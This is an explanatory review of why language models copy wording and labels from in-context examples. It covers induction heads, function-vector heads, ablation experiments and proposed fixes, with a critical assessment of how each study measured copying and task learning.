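# Reducing how much language models copy from the examples in their prompts

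## How language models copy from examples, and how a fix is judged

In-context learning is a language model's ability to infer a task from examples in its prompt and perform it without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). Each in-context example pairs an input with its desired output, and the model has to work out how the two are related and apply that to a new input. In-context learning drew wide attention in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, because people could get one model to translate or do arithmetic by writing a prompt instead of training a separate system for each task. But the model sometimes repeats the wording or answers of the examples instead of applying the pattern they illustrate, which is a characteristic failure of in-context learning. Researchers have tried to reduce this copying by weakening or removing parts of the network, changing how they train it,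 altering the procedure that picks each next word, and rewriting the examples.

A language model makes a copying error when it gives a wrong answer that matches one of the answers in the prompt's examples. For instance, a prompt might list "Dolphin 2, Beautiful 5, Octopus" and leave the last number open. The numbers count vowels, so the answer is 3, and a model that answers 2 or 5 has made a copying error. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024) defined the term this way in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, with their own vowel-counting prompt (New York 2, Lyon 1, and then Florida, which should get 3). They later used the same puzzle to find neurons to prune.

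The definition is easy to apply, but it counts any wrong answer that matches an answer in the examples, whatever caused the match. A model that cannot count vowels might guess a number from 1 to 5 at random. On the Octopus prompt, its wrong guesses would be 1, 2, 4 and 5, and half of those appear in the examples. Half its errors would then count as copying errors even though it copied nothing. When a task has few possible answers, a high share of copying errors is hard to interpret without comparing it with the share that guessing would produce.

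In longer text, the same fault appears as verbatim reuse, in which the model reproduces a run of words from an in-context example where the task calls for new text. Suppose a shop gives a model one complaint and a human agent's reply, "We are sorry your kettle arrived cracked, and a replacement will leave our warehouse tomorrow." The next customer complains that the shop took her payment twice. The model writes, "We are sorry about the double charge, and a replacement will leave our warehouse tomorrow."

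The usual approach is to count overlap with the sample reply, because there is no single correct reply to check the model's reply against. The model's reply contains 13 sequences of three consecutive words, and 7 of them (54%) also occur in the sample reply. One of the 7 is the stock opening "We are sorry", which nobody would mind. Counting ten-word sequences instead gives an overlap of zero, because the borrowed clause is only eight words long, so this count misses the copied promise of a kettle. The result therefore depends heavily on the sequence length, and it should be compared with a baseline. One reasonable baseline is the overlap between the model's reply and sample replies that were not in its prompt, since stock phrases will turn up there too.

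Current models do copy long runs of text from their prompts. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) reports overlap counts for seven models reasoning through problems in long prompts. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, between 20.0% (Claude) and 43.7% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the three-item sequences in the reasoning text also appeared in the prompt. At 64,000 tokens, 52.7% of the ten-item sequences in Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning were direct copies. However, the models were copying from the problem text into their reasoning, and some of this may be harmless note-taking. There is much less evidence on how often models copy sentences from sample outputs. One indirect sign comes from *CopyBench* (2024), a benchmark for the reproduction of copyrighted text. Two of its three prompt templates for continuing a literary passage include an instruction to leave the example passages out of the answer, apparently to guard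 against such copying.

Users often want a model to copy. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) lists cases where copying is needed, such as identifiers and configuration values in code, and passages that a lawyer needs as verbatim evidence. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes a training set of 800 prompts, sorted by how much copying each requires. About 10.6% require exact reproduction (echo this JSON record, extract this quotation), 77.7% are open-ended prompts where copying is incidental and often unwanted, and the rest mix the two. These proportions reflect how the compilers built the set and don't estimate real use, but they show why simply making a model worse at copying is a poor fix.

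### The parts of a model that later experiments change

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every position in the text, it computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Generating text means picking a token, appending it, and running the model again. Some fixes change only how tokens are picked and leave the network unchanged.

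Inside the network, each position carries a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises in turn. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the revision at the last position as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, each $a_{\ell j}$ is the contribution of one attention head, and $m_\ell$ is the contribution of the feed-forward part. Attention heads move information between positions. A head gives every earlier position a weight (how much it "attends" to that position), combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the current vector. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time and consists of many neurons. Each neuron computes a single number and adds its own fixed vector multiplied by that number.

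Because the layer is a sum, researchers can change a single term. Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what depends on it, by setting the contribution to zero or to its average over many inputs. Many researchers prefer the average, because a zero can put later layers in a state that never occurred in training, so that part of the measured damage comes from the method itself. Rescaling multiplies the contribution by a factor, which makes it larger or smaller without removing it.

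### The induction circuit

The best-understood copying mechanism in these networks is the induction circuit, which needs at least two attention heads in different layers. It operates on sequences of the form A B … A, where the letters stand for any two tokens and the dots for whatever comes between them. At the position of B, a head in an earlier layer, called the previous-token head, attends one place back and writes information about A into B's vector, which marks B as the successor of an A.

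When the model later reaches the second A, an induction head in a higher layer compares the current token with the marks at all the earlier positions. The mark at B matches, so the head attends to B. It then writes what it reads there into the current vector in a form that raises B's logit, making B a more likely next token.

The circuit works whatever A and B are, even if they are nonsense or names that weren't in the model's training data. It needs two layers, because a single head can compare two tokens but has no access to what came before either of them. Some models get the same result in another way. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) saw signs that GPT-2 has a version that uses positions. An earlier head finds the position where the current token last appeared, and the induction head attends to the position after that.

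The circuit can also run again on its own output. Once the model has produced B, the circuit looks for an earlier B and promotes whatever came next. Olsson and colleagues give the example of a text that begins "The cat sat on the mat" and later returns to "The cat", where induction heads promote "sat on the mat". Repeating this step could plausibly lead to verbatim reuse. In the kettle reply, the words "and a" had occurred once before, in the sample, where "replacement" followed them. Induction heads could clearly produce the sentence, but the claim that they do so in a large commercial model is an inference from much simpler tests.

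Those tests measure two things, and it pays to keep them apart. Prefix matching concerns where a head attends. The usual test feeds the model a string of $s$ random tokens twice over, so that nothing except the repetition helps to predict the second copy. In the notation of Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, the score of head $h$ in layer $l$ is

$$\text{PrefixMatching}(l,h)=\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1}A^{(l,h)}_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

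where $A^{(l,h)}_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the share of its attention that the head, at the $i$-th token of the second copy, places on the token that came next in the first copy. A head that always looks in the right place scores 1.

Olsson and colleagues measure copying by how much a head raises the logit of the token it attends to, as a share of all the logits it raises, scaled from −1 to 1. They define an induction head as one that both matches prefixes and copies. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one head that repeats text literally scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. Another, which follows a sentence through its English, French and German versions, scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. In their models with more than 16 layers, they also found a few heads that match prefixes well but have negative copying scores. These heads attend to the token that would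 continue the repetition but raise the logits of other tokens instead. A drop in prefix matching therefore doesn't prove that a model copies less, and an intervention might in principle change only what a head does with the token it finds, without affecting how it finds it.

### Why suppressing copying might damage learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large models. They suggested that these heads complete the pattern A* B* … A with B, where A* resembles A and B* resembles B in some internal representation. Literal copying is the special case in which A* is identical to A and B* is identical to B.

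Part of their evidence is timing. They tracked 34 models through training, and in every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed within a narrow window early in training, during which the model also abruptly became better at using context. In the larger models, this happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. The gain from context rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) and stayed there. When they changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, a one-layer model improved abruptly too.

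They also looked at how the predictions changed, and found that useful and unwanted copying appeared together. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had appeared earlier in the text. But they got worse at "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had so far always preceded "Dursley" and the models now predicted that it would again.

Some heads can also match earlier text both by exact token and by category. One head that passes the random-token test also handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple snake: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category, often skipping lines that shared a word but belonged to another category. Although this matching is abstract, the head is still copying,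 because the number it helps to predict already appears on an earlier line of the prompt.

If the hypothesis is right, ablating an induction head to stop it from repeating a stale answer also removes the ability to find the relevant example. The evidence for this is stronger in small models than in large ones. Olsson and colleagues ran ablations on small attention-only models and called the evidence there strong and causal. They had no ablations for large models, and rated the evidence that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning in those models as medium and correlational.

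The word "learning" is also ambiguous. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This is a reasonable measure of whether context helps, but it includes every kind of help, even the simple recurrence of names. In this reference, in-context learning has a narrower meaning: performing a task inferred from examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, suggest calling the first measure token-loss difference so that people don't confuse the two. An attention head could matter a great deal for one of these and hardly at all for the other.

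### Function-vector heads, the rival account

Todd and colleagues described a different mechanism. On their account, certain attention heads, called function-vector heads, output a compact representation of the task itself ("give the opposite of this word"), and later layers act on it.

The procedure for finding these heads amounts to a definition. Run the model on many prompts for one task, say antonyms, and record each head's average output at the last token. Then shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates anything and the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. Now replace the output of one head with its average from the intact prompts, leave everything else as it is, and measure how much of the lost probability comes back:

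$$\text{effect}(a)=f(\tilde p \mid a:=\bar a)[y]-f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar a$ is the head's average output on intact prompts, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of the correct answer $y$. The function-vector heads are those with the largest effect across many tasks, and a task's function vector is the sum of their average outputs for that task. Todd and colleagues used the top ten heads in GPT-J, an open model with 448 attention heads.

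Function-vector heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, as an induction head might, so attention patterns don't distinguish the two types very well. An induction head's output promotes a particular token, while a function-vector head's output helps the model produce an answer it has not yet seen. If function-vector heads are responsible for most of a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt, researchers could weaken induction heads without losing much of that ability. Ablation experiments have tested which type of head this ability depends on more.

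### What a fair test needs

A fix for copying can fail by leaving the copying in place or by removing useful behaviour along with it. Counts of copying errors, or of overlapping sequences in longer text, detect only the first failure, so a model that can no longer write coherently will still score very well on them.

Checking for the second kind of failure requires two types of task, and Şahin and colleagues give an example of each. In an extractive task, the model must copy the answer from the input. After "foil car purple: foil", the input "pen cloud window" should yield "pen". In an abstractive task, the model must produce an answer that is not in the input. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing", the input "Egypt" should yield "Cairo". Abstractive tasks test whether a model still learns from its examples after a fix, and extractive tasks test whether it can still copy when copying is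 right, which is what the person with the JSON record cares about.

Accuracy on abstractive tasks can be a very misleading measure of learning when there are few possible answers. For example, suppose a test has 100 film reviews, 60 of them positive, and each prompt shows five labelled reviews, three positive and two negative. One model ignores the review and repeats the most common label in the prompt, so it answers "positive" every time and scores 60%. A second model evaluates each review, makes some mistakes, and also scores 60%. If a fix stopped the first model from repeating labels from the prompt, its score would collapse. Judged on accuracy alone, the fix would seem to have destroyed the model's in-context learning, even though the model never had any. Counting copying errors is no better here, because the count includes the first model's 40 wrong answers but leaves out the 60 right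 answers it produced in the same way.

A target-excluded test removes the ambiguity by using only examples whose answers differ from the correct answer to the query, so copying can't succeed. Each review now comes with five examples of the opposite sentiment. The first model scores zero, and all 100 of its answers count as copying errors. The second should keep much of its 60% score.

Şahin and colleagues ran both the standard test and the target-excluded test on an ordinary model with a billion parameters, without any fix applied. Its accuracy at labelling sentiment was 64.6% in the standard test and 2.7% in the target-excluded one. At sorting news stories by topic, it fell from 32.7% to 0.3%. Accuracy at naming a country's capital hardly changed (29.6% and 30.7%), as one would expect when two examples seldom share a capital. The standard prompts came from a collection that Todd and colleagues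 assembled, which much later work also uses.

The 2.7% score reflects both copying and a lack of information about which answers the task permits, so it should not be taken as the model's true ability to judge sentiment. In a task with two labels, excluding the query's correct label leaves only examples with the wrong one, and the word "positive" may not appear anywhere in the prompt. A careful human reader might also infer that the answer is always "negative". Tasks with many possible answers make a better test of copying, because exclusion removes almost nothing from the prompt. When a task has only a few labels, it is sensible to report both scores.

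The remaining requirement is a control. Removing 5% of a model's attention heads will make something worse, whichever heads they are. To show that a particular group of heads matters, researchers have to compare removing it with removing an equal number of heads at random, as Yin and Steinhardt do. Şahin and colleagues do the same for training. Their method drops certain positions from the training signal, and their control model drops the same number at random. Researchers should test the control for copying as well as accuracy. If random damage reduces copying about as much as the targeted intervention does, the researchers have impaired the model but learned little about where its copying comes from.

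Researchers developed nearly all of these methods for answers of a word or two. Şahin and colleagues, for example, let their models generate eight tokens per question. The methods fit the Octopus prompt well. For the kettle reply, they provide a likely mechanism and a standard of proof, but a test of verbatim reuse would also need sample outputs several sentences long, a count of the word sequences that the new text shares with them, and some judgement of whether the new text still serves its purpose.

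## Experiments that remove or weaken attention heads

If induction heads are responsible for both copying and learning from the examples in a prompt, removing them from a trained model should damage both. Several groups have tried this, and their results seem to conflict. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) reports that ablating 3% of the heads in a model with eight billion parameters reduced its accuracy on some simple pattern tasks to the level of random guessing. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as much harm as removing random heads, as long as the function-vector heads stayed in place. The two groups removed different heads and tested different tasks, and both differences matter for suppressing copying without doing much other harm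 to the model.

### Choosing heads and changing them

All these edits start from the layer sum. Give each head's contribution its own factor $\lambda$, and the altered output of layer $\ell$ is

$$\tilde h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j \lambda_{\ell j}\, a_{\ell j}$$

Multiplying a head's output by 0 is called zero ablation, and multiplying it by a factor between 0 and 1 weakens the head. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average. Later layers compute from the altered vector, so their contributions change as well.

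Attention knockout is a narrower edit that leaves the head in place but stops it from attending to chosen positions. A head computes a score for every earlier position and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. Setting a score to minus infinity gives that position a weight of zero, and the head's attention shifts to the remaining positions. The head therefore still writes to the vector, but with information from those positions. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes ablations on models of up to a billion parameters that avoid this side effect by keeping the attention weights as they are and zeroing only the head's output.

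The choice of heads matters at least as much as the edit. Crosbie and Shutova ranked heads by prefix matching, which records where a head looks. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, ranked them by what they do to the output. Their test resembles the one that identifies function-vector heads. The intact prompt is a string of random tokens in which B follows A and A later returns, and the corrupted prompt has a random token in place of B. A head's score is the share of B's lost logit that comes back when they insert the head's output from the intact run into the corrupted one:

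$$I=\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}(B)-\ell_{\text{corrupt}}(B)}{\ell_{\text{clean}}(B)-\ell_{\text{corrupt}}(B)}$$

A head with a score of 1 restores the whole loss by itself. A head that finds B and then lowers B's logit would score high on prefix matching but low on this test.

### What a model loses with its induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova studied Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. Few heads specialise in prefix matching. In Llama-3-8B, only about 3% scored 0.3 or more, though the highest score was 0.98. They mean-ablated the top-scoring 1% of heads and then the top 3%, or about 10 and 31 heads in Llama-3-8B. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers, so that depth alone could not explain a difference.

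Most of their tasks use patterns that a model is unlikely to have seen in training. In the repetition task, a string of four letters is labeled "Foo" if it repeats a pair (X H X H) and "Bar" if it is random. In the word-pair tasks, the label depends on the categories of the two words. For example, "grape shark" is Foo because it pairs a fruit with an animal, and "couch soldier" is Bar because it pairs furniture with a profession. In the two-label version, "mango monkey" never appeared in a prompt that asked about "mango shark", so the model had to match categories rather than look up a word it had seen.

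Accuracy in per cent, with the number of examples in the prompt in brackets:

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% ablated | Top 3% ablated | Top 3%, induction pattern blocked | Random 3% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition (10) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels (10) | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
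| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels (20) | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 45.2 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition (10) | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels (10) | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 83.3 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels (20) | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 37.4 | 73.1 |

On the repetition task, removing ten well-chosen heads lowered Llama-3-8B's score by 31.6 points, while removing ten random heads lowered it by 5.4. The larger model's scores mostly fell less, but removing 3% of its heads still lowered its score on the four-label task by 36 points.

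Ablation also harms performance on ordinary language tasks. For these tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. In Llama-3-8B, ablating the top 1% of heads removed 63.8% of that benefit on SUBJ, a test of whether a sentence is subjective, while ablating random heads removed 11.8%. On SST-2, which tests sentiment, the reduction was 113%, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none. On ETHOS, a hate-speech dataset, ablating the top heads was not clearly worse than ablating random heads.

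These experiments measure how much removing induction heads hurts performance, but they can't show a reduction in copying. The ten-example prompts contain both labels, and the test only lets the model choose between them, so every wrong answer counts as a copying error. By that count, ablating 1% of the heads raised copying errors on the repetition task from 8.7% to 40.3% of answers.

Crosbie and Shutova also tried blocking only the induction pattern. In the word-pair tasks, they stopped each token from attending to any token that directly followed an earlier one of the same category. Doing this to the top 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B lowered performance almost as much as fully ablating them (by 26.0 points on the repetition task, against 31.6), which suggests that the heads contribute to these tasks mainly through this pattern. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern usually hurt performance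 more than removing the heads altogether. This may be because a head that can't attend to the right label attends elsewhere and passes on irrelevant information, whereas mean ablation replaces the head's output with a harmless average.

### Removing induction heads but sparing function-vector heads

Crosbie and Shutova did not check whether the heads they removed also had another function. Yin and Steinhardt looked for such overlap in seven Pythia models (open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%.

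However, the scores are related. In most of the models, function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing the top 10% of heads by induction score is therefore likely to remove many strong function-vector heads too.

Yin and Steinhardt at first ignored this and mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads, testing each model on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random ones, much as Crosbie and Shutova found, but removing function-vector heads did the most. The two types looked more alike as the share of ablated heads grew.

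Then they repeated the experiment, but when removing induction heads, they spared any head in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did roughly as much harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still did serious damage, and the difference in harm between the two types grew with model size. The two types mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. The findings also held when they replaced each removed head's output with zero or with another head's output instead of using mean ablation.

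In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference (how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th) more than removing function-vector heads did, although this gap shrank as models grew. The models therefore lost some of their ability to use context, but the 19 tasks hardly depended on the part they lost. This is encouraging for a fix aimed at copying, because these heads repeat text and contribute little to task learning.

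Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy and prediction loss but did not count copying errors. They show that the edit does little harm by those measures, but the reduction in copying is only inferred from what induction heads do. It is also unclear how far their test rules out copied answers. They write that the target output is not part of the prompt, which might mean that no example shares the query's answer, or only that the model has to supply the answer itself. The difference matters because more than half of their evaluation tasks come from the collection that Todd and colleagues assembled, in which Şahin and colleagues found that some accuracy scores fall sharply when copying can't produce the right answer.

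When induction is suppressed may matter too. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had scored high on induction earlier in training, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head make the opposite change. They conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the function-vector mechanism, though they also consider that these heads may do several jobs at once. If the stepping-stone account is right, suppressing induction in a finished model could do little harm, while suppressing it during training might stop the more useful function-vector heads from forming. They suggest that experiment but did not run it.

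### Separate heads for wording and for meaning

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) divides induction heads into token-copying heads and concept-copying heads. Suppose a model splits "waxwing" into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and is about to copy the word from earlier in the text. A token-copying head attends to "w", the next token the model needs. A concept-copying head attends to "wing", the word's last token, where the model tends to store information about the whole word.

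Feucht and colleagues looked for token-copying heads with much the same patching method as Wang and colleagues, using random tokens. For concept-copying heads, they used multi-token words and names. They inserted a head's output at the position just before the word and measured the probability of the word's *second* token. A head that raises this probability must carry information about more than the next token. Few heads ranked near the top for both kinds of copying.

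They then ablated each type in four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The test prompts listed ten words, followed by a parallel list of translations, synonyms, antonyms or plain copies that the model had to continue. In Llama-2-7B, removing token-copying heads destroyed the ability to copy nonsense strings but left translations, synonyms and antonyms intact. Removing concept-copying heads damaged those three tasks but not nonsense copying. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either edit, since either type of head is enough for that. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly. The results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear, possibly because it was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, against 2 trillion or more for the others.

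In their most striking examples, they asked models to copy a passage verbatim after ablating the top 32 token-copying heads, about 3% of the total. One sentence ended "borrowing a kind of opalescent light from my poet's fiery orb". Llama-2-7B changed this to "borrowing from his fiery orb a kind of opalescent light", and it also dropped one phrase and reworded others earlier in the sentence. Of the 23 three-word sequences in its version, 6 (26%) also occur in the original, compared with 100% for an exact copy. Asked to copy a Python loop, an ablated Llama-3-8B wrote a one-line expression with the same meaning.

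Of the head experiments, this one comes closest to addressing verbatim reuse, because the wording changes and much of the meaning survives. But Feucht and colleagues present the paraphrases as illustrations and report no overlap score across many passages. They also had to tune the number of heads, since 32 was enough to produce paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether. The model had been told to copy, so every paraphrase was a mistake.

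### Why the experiments disagree

Neither model size nor the choice of measure explains the conflict. Yin and Steinhardt argue that earlier researchers overrated induction heads partly because they studied small models. That may well be true of Olsson and colleagues, but Crosbie and Shutova's two models are both larger than any of the 12 that Yin and Steinhardt tested. Crosbie and Shutova also measured accuracy on tasks with examples, as Yin and Steinhardt did.

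Overlap between head types is a better candidate. Crosbie and Shutova did not try to spare function-vector heads, and Yin and Steinhardt got a similar result when they didn't try to either. The knockout experiment doesn't fully settle the question, even though it targeted only the induction pattern. At the final colon of a prompt, its rule blocks attention to every token that followed an earlier colon, including all the labels. Function-vector heads also attend mostly to the answers in the examples, so the same block would have disabled them too.

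The tasks also differ in what the model must learn from the prompt. "Foo" means nothing, so a model can learn what it stands for only by finding similar items in the prompt and the labels that follow them. Most translations are already in the model's weights, and the examples only need to show that translation is wanted. Feucht and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, which allows a comparison within one model. Ablating the top 31 heads by prefix matching reduced the Foo and Bar letter tasks to guesswork, while ablating token-copying heads left translation largely intact. The two rankings differ, but heads that copy random tokens also tend to match prefixes (the correlation was 0.63 in Llama-2-7B).

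Both explanations probably hold to some degree. Rerunning the Foo and Bar tasks with the induction heads removed but the function-vector heads left intact would separate them. If accuracy holds up, the overlap between the two kinds of heads caused most of the damage. If accuracy still collapses, tasks with arbitrary labels need induction heads, and suppressing those heads will hurt anyone whose examples teach the model a private coding scheme, such as a shop that files its complaints under "K1" and "K2".

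### Heads that copy false labels

Before this dispute, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) had tried a more selective edit in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave models classification examples with consistently wrong labels, such as "negative" for every positive review and "positive" for every negative one. Across 14 datasets, GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, averaged 65.5% accuracy with correct examples and 37.4% with wrong ones. In tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the wrong label that the examples pointed to, as would be expected if it were copying the examples rather than merely being confused by them.

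To locate the cause, they applied the model's final output step to the vector after each layer, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. Accuracy was similar with correct and incorrect examples until about layer 13, then diverged. Zeroing all the attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy with incorrect examples to 47.6% and lowered it by only about a point with correct ones. Zeroing the feed-forward parts of the same layers made almost no difference.

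Next, they looked for heads that attend to the labels of examples in the same class as the query. With $L$ possible labels, the score of head $h$ for a query $x$ is

$$\text{PM}^h=\sum_{i:\,c(x_i)=c(x)}\text{Att}^h(x,y_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i:\,c(x_i)\neq c(x)}\text{Att}^h(x,y_i)$$

where $c(x)$ is the true class of $x$ and $\text{Att}^h(x,y_i)$ is the attention that the head pays to the label of example $i$. For a query about beetroot, a head scores high if it looks at the labels after "tomato" and "garlic" and ignores the label after a sport. Halawi and colleagues call the top heads false induction heads. They confirmed that the top five raise the logit of the false label by 6.5 more than that of the correct one, where sets of five random heads averaged about zero.

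Setting those five heads to zero, about 1% of the heads in GPT-J, reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect examples by an average of 38.9%. Accuracy with correct examples fell only slightly. Removing five random heads barely helped and sometimes widened the gap. The researchers had chosen the heads using a toy dataset of vegetables, sports and animals, but removing them also worked across the 14 real datasets, so the result isn't due to choosing heads that suited the test data.

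More than 60% of the gap remained. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the components involved, or that zero ablation itself caused some errors. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) identified two more groups of heads that help to process false examples, which gives some support to the first explanation.

A more basic objection is that a model following consistently swapped labels is arguably learning what the examples show. Halawi and colleagues respond that the truth of the labels does affect the model. Stopping at an earlier layer gave better-than-chance accuracy when the labels were "Positive" and "Negative", but not when they were replaced with "A" and "B".

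That result also suggests why the edit hurt performance so little. A head that copies the label from examples of the same class will promote the right label when the examples are correct. GPT-J could do without this help because it could rely on the ordinary meaning of "positive". Labels such as Foo and Bar have no such meaning, so with them the same edit might hurt performance as much as Crosbie and Shutova's did. The edit is therefore a reasonable way to counter wrong labels in familiar tasks, but its use is doubtful wherever the examples define the labels.

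### Weakening heads as the output grows

Wang and colleagues studied a different fault, which they call the repetition curse. A model asked to repeat a token a set number of times often keeps going until it reaches its length limit. They attribute this to induction heads that come to dominate the output. Each repetition gives an induction head another match to promote, which makes further repetition more likely. They measure the induction heads' share of all the heads' influence, $\tau$, and call the induction heads "toxic" when $\tau$ reaches 0.65.

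Their fix keeps the heads but divides their output by a number that grows with the text. At the $t$-th generated token, each of the top 2% of heads gets the factor

$$\lambda_t=\frac{1}{\log(t+2)}$$

With natural logarithms, this is 0.91 at the first token, 0.40 at the tenth, 0.22 at the hundredth and 0.16 at the 512th. If a head's influence shrinks in proportion to its output, as Wang and colleagues assume, the new share is

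$$\tilde\tau_t=\frac{\tau_t}{(1-\tau_t)\log(t+2)+\tau_t}$$

A share of 0.65 at the hundredth token would then fall to about 0.29, well below the threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested this by asking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 512 repetitions. Halving the heads' output throughout did not stop the runaway text. The logarithmic factor did, but the model produced only 118.9 repetitions, less than a quarter of the number requested. They write that the model "accurately follows repetition counts up to 512", but their table contradicts this. A stronger factor of $1/t$ gave 186.7 repetitions. The edit evidently stops loops, but there is little sign that it restores the model's control over how much to repeat.

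Wang and colleagues report that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose only slightly, from 2.21 to 2.25, on a mix of stories, technical writing and dialogue. But a model can write fluent text without learning from examples, so this result doesn't show that in-context learning was preserved. They give no accuracy scores for tasks with examples, and they acknowledge that suppressing induction heads could weaken in-context learning.

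The theory may also cover only some kinds of repetition. Mahaut and Franzon (2025) found two parallel mechanisms behind repetition, and the in-context circuit is only one of them. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that adopts the idea of toxic induction heads, also describes their work. Part of the signal also grows in repetition neurons after it leaves the heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies both these neurons and the heads.

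The schedule is poorly suited to reducing copying from examples because its factor depends on how much the model has written, regardless of what it is writing. It gives little protection at the start, where a short reply may copy its opening words from an example. By the 500th token, it has reduced induction heads to a sixth of their strength, even if the model is writing a long report and has to quote a contract clause at that point.

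### Heads that suppress copying, and self-repair

Some attention heads already counteract copying. Olsson and colleagues reported an early sign of this when they found heads with negative copying scores. A copy-suppression head lowers the score of a token that is already in the context, and interpretability researchers have traced one in detail in a late layer of GPT-2 Small. When earlier layers have raised the score of a token that also appears earlier in the text, this head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the score again. It lowers the score more when the prediction is stronger, which reduces overconfident copying.

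A ranking based on prefix matching alone could mistakenly select a head with a negative copying score, and ablating that head would increase copying. Crosbie and Shutova say they use prefix matching because many irrelevant heads have high copying scores. That is a good reason not to rank heads by copying scores alone, but it doesn't justify ignoring negative scores. Measuring each head's effect on the output, as Feucht and colleagues do, is safer.

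Copy suppression can also hide part of the effect of an ablation. Suppose an induction head adds 4 to the logit of a repeated word, and a later suppression head subtracts 1.5, for a net gain of 2.5. When the induction head is ablated, the suppression head subtracts only 0.3. The logit falls by 2.8, even though the ablated head was contributing 4. This is one form of self-repair, in which later components respond to an ablation in a way that offsets part of it.

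Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small uses a few attention heads to supply "Mary". When researchers ablate those heads, others that normally contribute little, called backup heads, supply the name instead.

The later layers kept running after each edit, so every accuracy figure in these experiments includes any such repair. A small effect can mean that a head did little or that something else took over. Either could explain Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads hardly matter in larger models. The distinction is unimportant if the only concern is whether the edit harms task performance, since the model can still do the task either way. It matters for copying because, if backup heads can restore a model's ability to learn from examples, they might restore its copying too. Detecting that would require counting copied text directly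 after the edit.

The formula for altered layers also allows factors above 1. These could be used to strengthen a copy-suppression head while leaving the induction heads unchanged, which might preserve more of the induction heads' useful functions, but none of these experiments tested this.

### Sentences copied from an example

None of these studies measured how much wording a model's new text shared with a sample output. The evidence that editing heads would reduce verbatim copying therefore comes mainly from the paraphrases reported by Feucht and colleagues, with some support from Yin and Steinhardt's finding that removing induction heads can do little harm. Together, these results make it plausible that weakening a few dozen token-copying heads would reduce long runs of copied words in an open model of seven or eight billion parameters, but the size of the reduction is unknown.

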